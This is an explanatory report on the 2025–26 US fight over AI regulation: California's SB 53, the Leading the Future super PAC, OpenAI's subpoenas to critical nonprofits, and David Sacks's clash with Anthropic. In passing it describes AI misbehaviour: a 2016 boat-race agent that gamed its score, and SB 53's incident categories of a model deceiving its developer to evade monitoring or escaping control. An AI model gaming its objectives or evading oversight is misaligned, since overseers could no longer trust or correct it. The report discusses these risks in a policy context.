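# The political conflict over AI safety in late 2025: super PACs, David Sacks and Anthropic

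## State AI laws and the launch of Leading the Future, to August 2025

In the second half of 2025, a disagreement over how the United States should regulate advanced artificial intelligence became an open political conflict. Investors and executives put tens of millions of dollars into a campaign against candidates who favoured strict rules. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, subpoenaed nonprofits that had criticised it. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, of "regulatory capture", meaning bending regulation to serve itself. Supporters of safety rules then formed their own political groups, and the two camps spent against each other in the 2026 elections.

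The conflict grew out of a gap in federal law. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI statute, as Erie News Now's *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium* noted, so state legislatures were writing their own. Technology companies that sell the same model in every state wanted one national rule. They could get one through preemption, in which a federal measure overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. Many people on both sides said they would welcome a national standard, but they disagreed over whether Congress should block state laws before it had written anything to replace them.

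### The moratorium vote

In the spring of 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium that would have preempted state AI laws by barring states from enforcing them. It was part of the budget package that President Trump called his "big, beautiful bill". Andreessen Horowitz, one of Silicon Valley's largest venture capital firms, and OpenAI both supported the moratorium, according to *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

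The Senate's version was milder. Republicans on the Commerce Committee first tied it to federal money for internet infrastructure. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that by the time of the vote, a state that regulated AI would have lost only access to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated with Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the committee, over cutting the measure's length from ten years to five. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, attacked their compromise as "just another giveaway to tech companies". IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that she likened it to a stronger Section 230, the federal provision that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post.

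The compromise collapsed. Blackburn then joined Cantwell, the Republican Susan Collins and the Democrat Ed Markey in an amendment to delete the provision, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). The Senate adopted it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025, during a 27-hour voting session. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against. Trump signed the budget bill without the moratorium three days later, though Inside Privacy, a legal news site, wrote that the measure had failed "for now".

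The 99-1 margin is a poor guide to what senators thought of the ban. Cruz had just been trying to save a shorter version, but he must have voted with the 99, since Tillis cast the only vote against removing it. Once the deal had failed, a senator gained little by defending the clause. Cantwell's statement in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* defended state consumer protection and also called for a new federal framework. The rejected ban came with no federal standard, so the vote left open how the Senate would treat a ban that included one.

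The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on Resounding Rebuke of AI Regulation Moratorium in the Senate* (2025) credited a bipartisan coalition with stopping a "gift to the tech industry". For such groups, the vote showed that opposition to preemption could unite people who agreed on little else. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, reported that the moratorium's backers had already signalled plans for a new version. Argument and lobbying had kept the support of only one senator, so the obvious next step was to make it politically riskier to vote against the industry. Leading the Future's launch statement, issued eight weeks after the Senate vote, does not mention it, so the connection is an inference, though the overlap in the people involved makes it a fairly safe one.

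### What SB 53 requires

While Congress argued, California was close to passing SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill was State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt to regulate "frontier" models, the largest and most powerful general-purpose AI systems. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the first, stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. He then convened a working group, whose June 2025 report supplied the principles for SB 53.

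Legislators continued to scale back SB 53 to meet objections. They dropped the independent audits due to start in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million, and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Anthropic supported the bill. Two industry associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, and three more business groups opposed it unless amended. The committee's staff cautioned that some of these groups might not have had time to react to the latest amendments. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, five weeks after Leading the Future's launch.

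The signed act, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, applies two thresholds. A company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. It is a "large frontier developer" if it is also true that the company and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The duties divide like this:

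| Duty or sanction | Frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Publish a basic transparency report with each new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments to that report | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use of models | No | Yes |
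| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Run an anonymous internal channel for whistleblowers | No | Yes |
| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The safety framework ("frontier AI framework" in the act) is a public document in which a large developer describes how it judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it does about the danger. It must also cover the use of outside assessors and the protection of model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, against theft. The act defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological,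 radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human supervision; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The act sets no minimum level of safety, but the company must follow the framework it publishes, and the state can penalise it if it does not.

A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million has four obligations. One is to publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the developer's website, a way for people to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A company that already publishes this information in a model card has complied. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, also says that every frontier developer must publish transparency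 reports, regardless of revenue.

The smaller developer must also report any critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include losing control of a model, if this causes injury, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk, though the act excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. It also may not silence or punish employees in safety roles for reporting serious dangers or violations to the authorities, and must tell them of their right to do so.

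The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under that clause, although an employee who suffers retaliation can still sue it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

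The act also covers some companies below $500 million, so it is not a law for giant companies alone. But these companies are few and unusual, because they must be training models at the very top of the scale. An ordinary startup has no duties under the act. The position of a startup that adapts someone else's frontier model is less clear. The act counts the original training run towards a model's total computing power, but it defines a developer by the computing power that "the person has used", which seems to exclude such a startup. Each camp can cite the findings, in which the legislature states its intention to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier but also warns that their models may one day need "additional legislation".

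### Super PACs and the Fairshake model

Leading the Future relied mainly on the super PAC, a type of political committee that dates from 2010. That year the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United v. FEC* that corporations and unions may spend their own money on independent political advertising. A federal appeals court then held in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* that the government cannot cap donations to groups that only fund such advertising. According to the Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024), both courts reasoned that spending a candidate has not arranged cannot buy favours from that candidate.

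A super PAC may take unlimited sums from individuals, companies and unions, whereas an individual may give an ordinary political action committee at most $5,000 a year. A super PAC may spend its money on urging voters to elect or defeat a named candidate. Under the Federal Election Commission's guidance *Registering as a Super PAC*, it may not give money to federal candidates or coordinate its advertising with them. It may not accept money from foreign nationals or federal contractors, and it must disclose its donors in public filings.

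Unlike super PACs, nonprofit advocacy groups organised under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code do not have to name their donors. They can run advertisements that praise or criticise a candidate over an issue so long as they avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat". A network with both kinds of group can shift its spending between disclosed and undisclosed money.

The cryptocurrency industry had used a similar network in 2024. Its super PAC, Fairshake, whose largest donors included Andreessen Horowitz, spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat who lost a Senate primary in California, and helped unseat Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio and a critic of crypto. It also backed friendly candidates in both parties, some of whom later helped pass rules the industry wanted. The strategy is to raise a very large fund and spend part of it against a few opponents and on allies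 in both parties. If it works, most of the effect comes from the unspent money, because other politicians avoid opposing the industry for fear of becoming targets.

It is hard to say how well the method works. Brown was a Democrat defending a seat in a state that Trump carried, and he might have lost anyway. The method can also alienate donors. Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook*, reports that the investor Ron Conway, a large Democratic donor who had given Fairshake $500,000, broke with it in the summer of 2024 over $12 million of advertisements for Brown's Republican challenger. The method may also work less well for AI than for crypto. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who co-founded the rival network Public First, told NOTUS (2026) that AI is a technology "that everyone has a view on", so a campaign cannot count on a complacent public. Carson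 was an interested party, but his point is reasonable.

### The launch of Leading the Future

Leading the Future went public on 25 August 2025, saying it had "more than $100 million in initial funding already committed". The supporters named in its statement, which Georgia CEO reprinted as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), were Andreessen Horowitz; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna; Conway; Joe Lonsdale, an investor and co-founder of the data company Palantir; and the AI search company Perplexity. The network would consist of federal and state super PACs and 501(c)(4) groups, and would begin work in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio before expanding nationally in 2026.

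Leading the Future's two directors came from opposite parties. Zac Moffatt runs Targeted Victory, a Republican digital campaign firm. Josh Vlasto had worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo, and had been a spokesman for Fairshake since 2023. The new group deliberately resembled Fairshake. Both had separate affiliates for each party, according to Citation Needed, a project that tracks political money. The next day Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced its own super PAC, with tens of millions of dollars for California candidates who favoured lighter regulation of technology.

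In its launch statement, the group said it would support policies that "unlock the transformative and economic benefits of AI" and oppose policies and politicians that would stifle innovation or help China overtake the United States. The statement proposed no federal rule and did not use the word preemption. The directors argued against state laws in remarks to the Wall Street Journal, describing a "vast force" that wanted to slow down AI deployment and "erect a patchwork of regulation". But SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) reported that the group favoured "sensible guardrails", and Vlasto later denied to CNBC that it opposed state laws as such. The Washington Post's *Funding battle to influence US politicians and voters over AI* (2025) reported that the founders also aimed to quash the debate within the industry over whether AI might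 one day overpower humanity.

The patchwork argument has force in principle. If many states define a frontier model or a reportable incident slightly differently, a company has to track every version, which is harder with a small legal department than a large one. New York's legislature had already passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, that June. The directors' words describe SB 53 less well. The act requires no licence or waiting period before a company releases a model, so it is a weak example of a law that slows deployment. It also gives way to federal law wherever Congress preempts it, and blocks California's cities and counties from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk. For incident reporting, it lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard, though none existed in August 2025.

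### Money pledged, money received and OpenAI's part in it

Several early reports treated the $100 million as cash in hand. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), its filing with the FEC for 2025, shows how the money actually came in:

| Donor | Amount | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Andreessen Horowitz's management company | $25 million | 22 August 2025 |
| Perplexity | $100,000 | 22 August 2025 |
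| Greg Brockman | $12.5 million | 12 September 2025 |
| Anna Brockman | $12.5 million | 12 September 2025 |

By the day of the launch, the lead super PAC had received $25.1 million, about a quarter of the announced sum. By the end of the year it had received $50.1 million, all but $100,000 of it from one venture capital firm and one married couple. The filing attributes the firm's gift equally to its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and does not list Conway or Lonsdale. Conway gave $500,000 to one affiliated super PAC and Lonsdale's company gave $250,000 to another, so the "coalition" described in the launch statement had a very narrow funding base.

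NOTUS reported that the network claimed to have raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, about $74 million more than its federal committees disclosed. Part of the difference had probably been pledged but not yet given. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that Andreessen and Horowitz had each doubled their contributions by the end of March 2026, which brought the lead committee's total to $75.5 million. Some of the difference may also have gone to the network's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors.

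OpenAI is not on the list. A summary in Moore's article wrongly named the company among the group's funders, an easy mistake because its president, Brockman, was one of the network's founding backers. The filing records Brockman as an individual and OpenAI only as his employer. OpenAI stated in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had given nothing to any super PAC, that the Brockmans acted in a personal capacity, and that it neither directed Leading the Future nor had visibility into its operations.

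The public record supports OpenAI's account of super PAC donations but is less clear on its wider claim of distance from Leading the Future. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was among those who advised on setting up the network. OpenAI confirmed that the founders had consulted him but said he had no current involvement. In May 2026, Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, told Transformer in a text message that OpenAI was one of four entities that funded his work. Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received OpenAI money, and OpenAI also denied giving any to Build American AI. Leamer was in a position to know, but he may have been using the company's name as shorthand for Brockman. The nonprofit's donors are secret, so no public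 filing can show whether OpenAI was one of them.

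## OpenAI's subpoenas to Encode and other critics, August to October 2025

In August 2025, the month Leading the Future launched, OpenAI was trying to find out who funded its critics by using third-party subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony from people who are not parties to a lawsuit. Elon Musk had brought the lawsuit in this case, and OpenAI suspected that he was behind some of the nonprofits opposing its plans. One of them, Encode, was also campaigning for SB 53 while the legislature debated it. OpenAI asked Encode's general counsel for all his documents about the bill.

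### Musk's lawsuit and Encode's brief

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. By 2024 he had a competing company, xAI, and he sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, accusing them of abandoning OpenAI's charitable purpose. OpenAI planned to move control of its operations to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit against shareholders' financial interests. Musk asked a federal court in Oakland for a preliminary injunction to block the change until trial.

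Encode supported that request. Sneha Revanur founded the youth-led group in 2020, when she was 15, and by 2025 it had three full-time employees. On 27 December 2024, Encode submitted an amicus brief, which lets an outsider give a court its view of a case. Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) backed only the part of Musk's motion that sought to stop the restructuring. The group argued that OpenAI's nonprofit board had a legal duty to its charitable mission, whereas the directors of a public benefit corporation owe the public no duty. In its charter, OpenAI had also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. Encode asked how a company answerable to investors could keep that promise. Encode's (2024) press release included supportive statements from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate,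 and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the brief but denied the injunction. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she called it "a toss-up" whether a charitable trust had ever existed, and offered a faster trial on that claim because of the public interest at stake.

OpenAI (2025) responded on 9 April with counterclaims. It alleged that Musk was trying to destroy a rival through press attacks, harassing legal claims and a "sham bid", the offer of about $97 billion that he and other investors had made for OpenAI's assets that February. Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the counterclaims on 12 August, as reported in Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025). The counterclaims gave OpenAI a proper reason to look into Musk's dealings with other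 people, because secret payments from him to nonprofits to attack the company would have been good evidence of a campaign.

### From the subpoenas to Calvin's thread

The first two subpoenas date from early August, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). One was addressed to Encode and the other to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner, according to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025).

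On 19 August a man knocked at Tyler Johnston's door in Oklahoma with similar papers. OpenAI subpoenaed both Johnston and the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. Johnston is its founder and only employee. The Midas Project had published *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on OpenAI's history (Field 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*).

The San Francisco Standard broke the story in September, reporting that OpenAI seemed to suspect Musk and other billionaire competitors of funding its critics but had offered little evidence. At that stage the demands appeared to concern only Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, whom Musk had reportedly tried to bring into his bid. Calvin told the paper that he had no such documents. He later told Goldman that he had kept the SB 53 request private so that a fight between Encode and OpenAI would not distract from the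 bill.

On 10 October, after SB 53 had become law, Calvin posted a thread on X accusing OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied the same day, posting the full list of document requests and inviting readers to judge for themselves.

### The nine requests

The blogger thezvi transcribed the list in *OpenAI #15*. In the table, "Musk" includes his companies and people acting for him, and FLI is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI.

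| No. | What OpenAI asked Calvin for | Tied to Musk or his bid? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Documents on any role Musk had in forming Encode | Yes |
| 2 | Documents on coordination with Musk, FLI, Meta or Zuckerberg in Encode's work concerning OpenAI or the lawsuit | Partly |
| 3 | Communications with the same four about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Partly |
| 4 | Documents on any gift, grant, loan or investment from Musk | Yes |
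| 5 | Documents showing all of Encode's funders, with amounts and dates | No |
| 6 | All documents on OpenAI's governance or structure, and any change to it | No |
| 7 | All documents on SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI | No |
| 8 | Documents on any role Musk had in an open letter to OpenAI about its restructuring | Yes |
| 9 | Documents on the February 2025 bid, or any other bid for OpenAI | Mostly |

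Most of the requests are what one would expect from a company looking for evidence of Musk's influence. Even thezvi, a harsh critic of OpenAI, did not fault it for request 4 and could see why it wanted the documents in request 8. Calvin himself said that if OpenAI had only asked Encode about its funders and its contacts with Musk, one might have argued that it was acting in good faith.

Requests 5, 6 and 7 go much further. Number 5 covers every donor, including people who have never met Musk. Number 6 covers anything Calvin had written or received about OpenAI's structure, which had been one of Encode's main subjects for most of a year. Number 7 mentions Musk only as an example, after the word "including", so the request is not limited to him. Calvin said that complying would have meant handing over private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. SB 53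 protects whistleblowers, so some of the people who had talked to Encode about the bill may have had good reason to fear OpenAI reading their messages.

Johnston's subpoena did not mention SB 53. It asked for all of the Midas Project's funding sources and all its documents on OpenAI's governance, changes to its structure and potential investments in it by for-profit companies. Neither Johnston nor his group had filed anything in the Musk case. Johnston said that if OpenAI had just asked whether Musk funded him, he would have replied "man I wish". He said an honest answer to the subpoena would have amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation and former employee he had spoken to about the restructuring.

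### Kwon's defence

Kwon first questioned Encode's funding. He said that Encode had been among the first outsiders to support Musk in court and had not fully disclosed its funding, and he found it odd that a safety group would side with Musk at all. OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. Encode had already told the court that only it and its lawyers had paid for the brief, but this did not cover the group's wider funding, which Kwon could still fairly say was not public. However, Encode had no more duty to publish its donors than Build American AI did, and OpenAI could have asked Musk, who was already a party to the case, whether he had given Encode anything. The suspicion itself was also weak. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher, replied that most people who work on AI safety were sceptical of OpenAI's restructuring.

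Kwon also called the subpoenas routine, saying a group that "inserts themselves into active litigation" should expect one. Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI, answered that filing an amicus brief does not make a group a party to the case, and that subpoenaing a nonprofit for filing one is highly unusual. He did accept that OpenAI was entitled to information from third parties about Musk's alleged harassment, provided that its requests were well founded and narrowly drawn. Page was not neutral, since he had worked with several of the subpoenaed groups on a letter against the restructuring. Timothy Lee, a journalist who had covered such cases for 20 years, said he had never heard of a company behaving like this. Kwon's argument also could not explain the subpoena to Johnston, who had filed no brief. Kwon answered that several groups, including the Midas Project, had "joined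 in" by campaigning against the restructuring, a reason that would apply to anyone who opposed the plan in public.

Kwon said that the demand for "all" documents in request 7, which concerned SB 53, is standard wording that lawyers on each side then narrow by negotiation. He is right about the convention, but the requests about Musk also say "all", and the word does little harm there. Request 7 is so broad because its subject is a bill. OpenAI's lawyers could have written it more narrowly, as they did in request 5, which asked only for documents "sufficient to show" who Encode's funders were. By Calvin's account, negotiation did not narrow request 7 either, because OpenAI never replied to Encode's formal objection. Kwon described civil exchanges between the two sides' lawyers, in which Calvin's lawyer said that some of the material did not exist and refused to provide the rest.

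Kwon was more persuasive about the deputy. He said that OpenAI's outside law firm had used its usual vendor, that deputies often work part-time delivering legal papers, and that someone had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. If so, the visit was much less sinister than it sounded in the thread, though still alarming for someone asked for his private messages.

### The letter to Newsom

Finally, Kwon claimed that OpenAI "did not oppose" SB 53 and had only commented on harmonising it with other standards. He added that OpenAI had been among the first companies to sign the European Union's code of practice for AI, and that it let its staff disagree publicly with its positions on regulation.

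The main evidence on this point is a letter that OpenAI sent to Newsom on 11 August, within days of the subpoenas to Encode. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) never mentions SB 53 by name. In it, Lehane asked California to treat a frontier developer as compliant with state requirements if it signed a parallel framework such as the EU code or entered into a "safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the code and had committed to working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, on testing its models for capabilities relevant to national security. Under Lehane's proposal, California would therefore have counted OpenAI as compliant from the first day.

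The EU code imposes duties of its own, and Lehane said that many of them resembled what California was considering, so the EU route had some substance. The federal route had much less, because an agreement to let an agency test models is no substitute for publishing a safety framework, reporting incidents to the state or protecting whistleblowers. The letter also included a request to exempt smaller developers. Together, the two requests would have left the law binding mainly on large companies that had signed neither kind of commitment.

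Kwon's statement is accurate only in the narrow sense that OpenAI did not ask Newsom to veto the bill. It did ask for an exemption that would have removed most of the bill's effect on OpenAI. Calvin's description of the letter as an attempt to "gut" SB 53 is closer to its substance than Kwon's "comments for harmonization". The signed act adopted only a small part of the idea, for incident reporting. In its public summary of the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned of "a patchwork of state rules", the same argument that Leading the Future's directors made two weeks later. By August 2026, after its own cybersecurity incidents, the company was asking California for more regulation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

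### What the magistrate judge limited

Calvin wrote that a magistrate judge had "chastised" OpenAI for its conduct in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side gathers evidence. thezvi went further and treated this as a rebuke for inquiries like the one into Encode. Neither identified the ruling. It was probably the one Koenig (2025) covered on 29 August in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, and if so, critics have overstated it.

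That dispute was about Musk's bid. OpenAI had subpoenaed Meta in June, and Quartz reported that OpenAI relied on a 9 July order holding that discovery about the bid was relevant to the first phase of the case. In late August, Musk's lawyers argued that OpenAI's further demands were irrelevant to that phase, while OpenAI's lawyers said the demands were targeted and would "span weeks, not years", according to Malay Mail (2025). The magistrate judge sided with Musk. Koenig described the order as blocking further discovery into the bid and postponing questions about it and about any involvement by Meta and Zuckerberg.

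The order therefore concerned the subject of request 9 and the references to Meta in requests 2 and 3. OpenAI had subpoenaed Calvin about three weeks earlier, when the July order still supported such questions. The new order decided only timing and did not settle whether OpenAI could ask a nonprofit to identify its donors or hand over its correspondence about a bill.

### The other recipients, and dissent inside OpenAI

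NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) counted at least seven nonprofits, including Encode and the Midas Project, that had received subpoenas after criticising OpenAI. Page named two more, the campaign group Eko and the legal advocacy group LASST. Neither had filed a brief in the Musk case. All the groups he listed had campaigned against the restructuring and publicly criticised Musk. Page also said that OpenAI had asked LASST about two other California bills, SB 1047 and AB 501. If he is right, the request about SB 53 was not an isolated drafting mistake.

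That still does not prove that OpenAI's leaders set out to punish the bill's supporters. Lee suggested another explanation, that the company had hired aggressive lawyers and supervised them badly. This fits the sprawling requests, but Kwon did not use it to defend the company. He defended the subpoenas as they stood, which made them company policy regardless of who had devised them.

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, also criticised the subpoenas. Writing in a personal capacity, and at what he called possibly "a risk to my whole career", he said that "this doesn't seem great". He agreed that Musk was "out to get us" and took no position on SB 53, but he was concerned about trust. He recalled the scandal over agreements that stopped departing employees from criticising OpenAI, which the company dropped after a former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, exposed them. He drew the lesson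 that OpenAI should not do "things that make us into a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

The main burdens on the recipients were legal work, lost time and worry. Calvin called it the most stressful period of his professional life. Page described the subpoenas as "an effective tax on criticism", since even a successful objection requires a lawyer. Johnston pointed out that they arrived in the weeks before the attorneys general of California and Delaware were to decide whether to approve the restructuring. He and Calvin both kept criticising OpenAI. Smaller groups may have decided to keep quiet, though nobody can count how many. The Chronicle of Philanthropy later listed the subpoenas among the reasons leaders of other nonprofits were uneasy about OpenAI and its foundation.

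### What the subpoenas produced, and how the case ended

Encode told OpenAI that it would hand over no documents because Musk did not fund it, and Calvin said he heard nothing more. Kwon complained in October that most of OpenAI's questions were still unanswered, but added that discovery had closed. In his two public statements, he cited no evidence that Musk had paid or directed either Encode or the Midas Project. OpenAI completed its restructuring in October.

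Musk's case reached trial on 27 April 2026. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that on 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury unanimously found that he had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict at once. The Decoder (2026) noted that the jurors had answered only the questions about timing, and that Musk said he would appeal.

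The verdict therefore did not vindicate either side of the argument over the subpoenas. The jury never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, the concern that had led Encode to file its brief. OpenAI had justified its questions by alleging that Musk was running a campaign against it, but that allegation also went undecided because the trial covered only three of Musk's claims and none of OpenAI's counterclaims.

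## David Sacks's accusation against Anthropic and the push for federal preemption, from October 2025

On 13 October 2025, three days after Calvin's thread about OpenAI, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of AI. David Sacks answered it the next day by accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture. By the end of the year, President Trump had signed an executive order against state AI laws.

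### Clark's essay

The essay, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), was the text of a talk Clark had given at a conference in Berkeley. He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds only clothes on a chair. But when people look closely at AI, Clark said, they find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He added in a preamble that his argument did not depend on whether AI systems are conscious. He feared behaviour that developers can neither fully explain nor predict.

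Clark's newest example was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released the month before. Its system card, the testing report released with it, recorded a jump in signs of "situational awareness". Clark said the model sometimes acted as though it knew it was a tool.

Clark's oldest example dated from 2016, when he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, both worked at OpenAI. They wrote about an AI agent that was learning to play a boat-racing game by trying to maximise its score. The agent learned to score more by circling in the middle of the course and repeatedly hitting the same barrel, crashing into walls and catching fire, so it never finished the race. The developers had used the score as a stand-in for what they wanted, and the agent maximised the score instead. Clark saw no difference in principle between the boat and a language model trained to be "helpful".

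Clark was also worried that AI systems were starting to help build their successors. They already wrote significant pieces of code for the tools and training systems behind later models. He said this was not yet self-improving AI, but he could not rule out that a future system would want a say in its own design.

His requests were modest by comparison. He wanted AI companies to listen more to the public, and he wanted the public to make them publish data. "Force us to share economic data," he wrote, and he called for the same with data on mental health, child safety and misaligned systems. The essay does not mention SB 53 or propose licences or limits on training.

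Critics could point to two passages. Clark wrote that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", which a suspicious reader could take as a plan. He also said that some people were "spending tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public that AI is just a tool. He named nobody, but Leading the Future had launched only seven weeks earlier.

### Sacks's reply, and who took sides

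Sacks quoted Clark's X post about the essay and wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

Clark found the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and had backed SB 53 only because Congress had not acted. He compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine, and said acting early could prevent the kind of harsh, reactive regulation that nuclear power had faced.

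Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, sided with Sacks, as Nolan (2025) described in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. He complained of an "AI safety industrial complex" that was using its influence in California to "sneak in" laws for the whole country. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, endorsed Sacks in one word. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist and Democratic donor, called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his firm, Greylock, had invested in it. Sacks did not address what Hoffman had said about AI, and replied that Hoffman was "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump".

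Sacks also denied targeting the company. After Bloomberg suggested that his criticism had fuelled federal scrutiny of Anthropic, he wrote that "nothing could be further from the truth" and pointed out that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use. He said Anthropic had chosen to present itself as an enemy of the administration.

### Amodei's statement of 21 October

Amodei (2025) answered Sacks at length, without naming him, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. Most of the statement lists common ground with the administration. Anthropic had a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Defense Department to develop prototypes for national security, and it offered Claude to federal agencies for $1. It had praised Trump's AI Action Plan, and Amodei quoted Vice President JD Vance with approval. He also rejected claims that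 Claude was unusually left-wing, citing a study by the conservative Manhattan Institute.

Amodei said that Anthropic had opposed the moratorium because it would have blocked state action "without offering a federal alternative". He said that the company preferred a uniform federal standard and had proposed one, but that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. He said that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption to protect startups. He added that harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers.

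In the statement, Amodei played down some of the differences, though he repeated his objection to selling advanced chips to China. He left out his past remarks about Trump, whom he had likened to a "feudal warlord", according to Nolan.

### The capture charge at its strongest

Sacks's post contained no argument, but a good one starts from the fact that many costs of regulation are fixed. Suppose, for illustration, that writing a safety framework, testing models against it and keeping the documents current costs $2 million a year. Amodei put Anthropic's revenue at an annual rate of $7 billion, so the company would spend about 0.03 per cent of that. A company with $50 million in revenue would spend 4 per cent. If ten states passed laws so different that no work for one could be reused for another, the smaller company would spend $20 million a year, or 40 per cent of its revenue.

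SB 53 may add almost nothing to Anthropic's costs. According to the legislature's findings in the act, the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, so the act mostly makes this practice mandatory for every developer of their size. A company can benefit from such a rule even if it also has to follow it.

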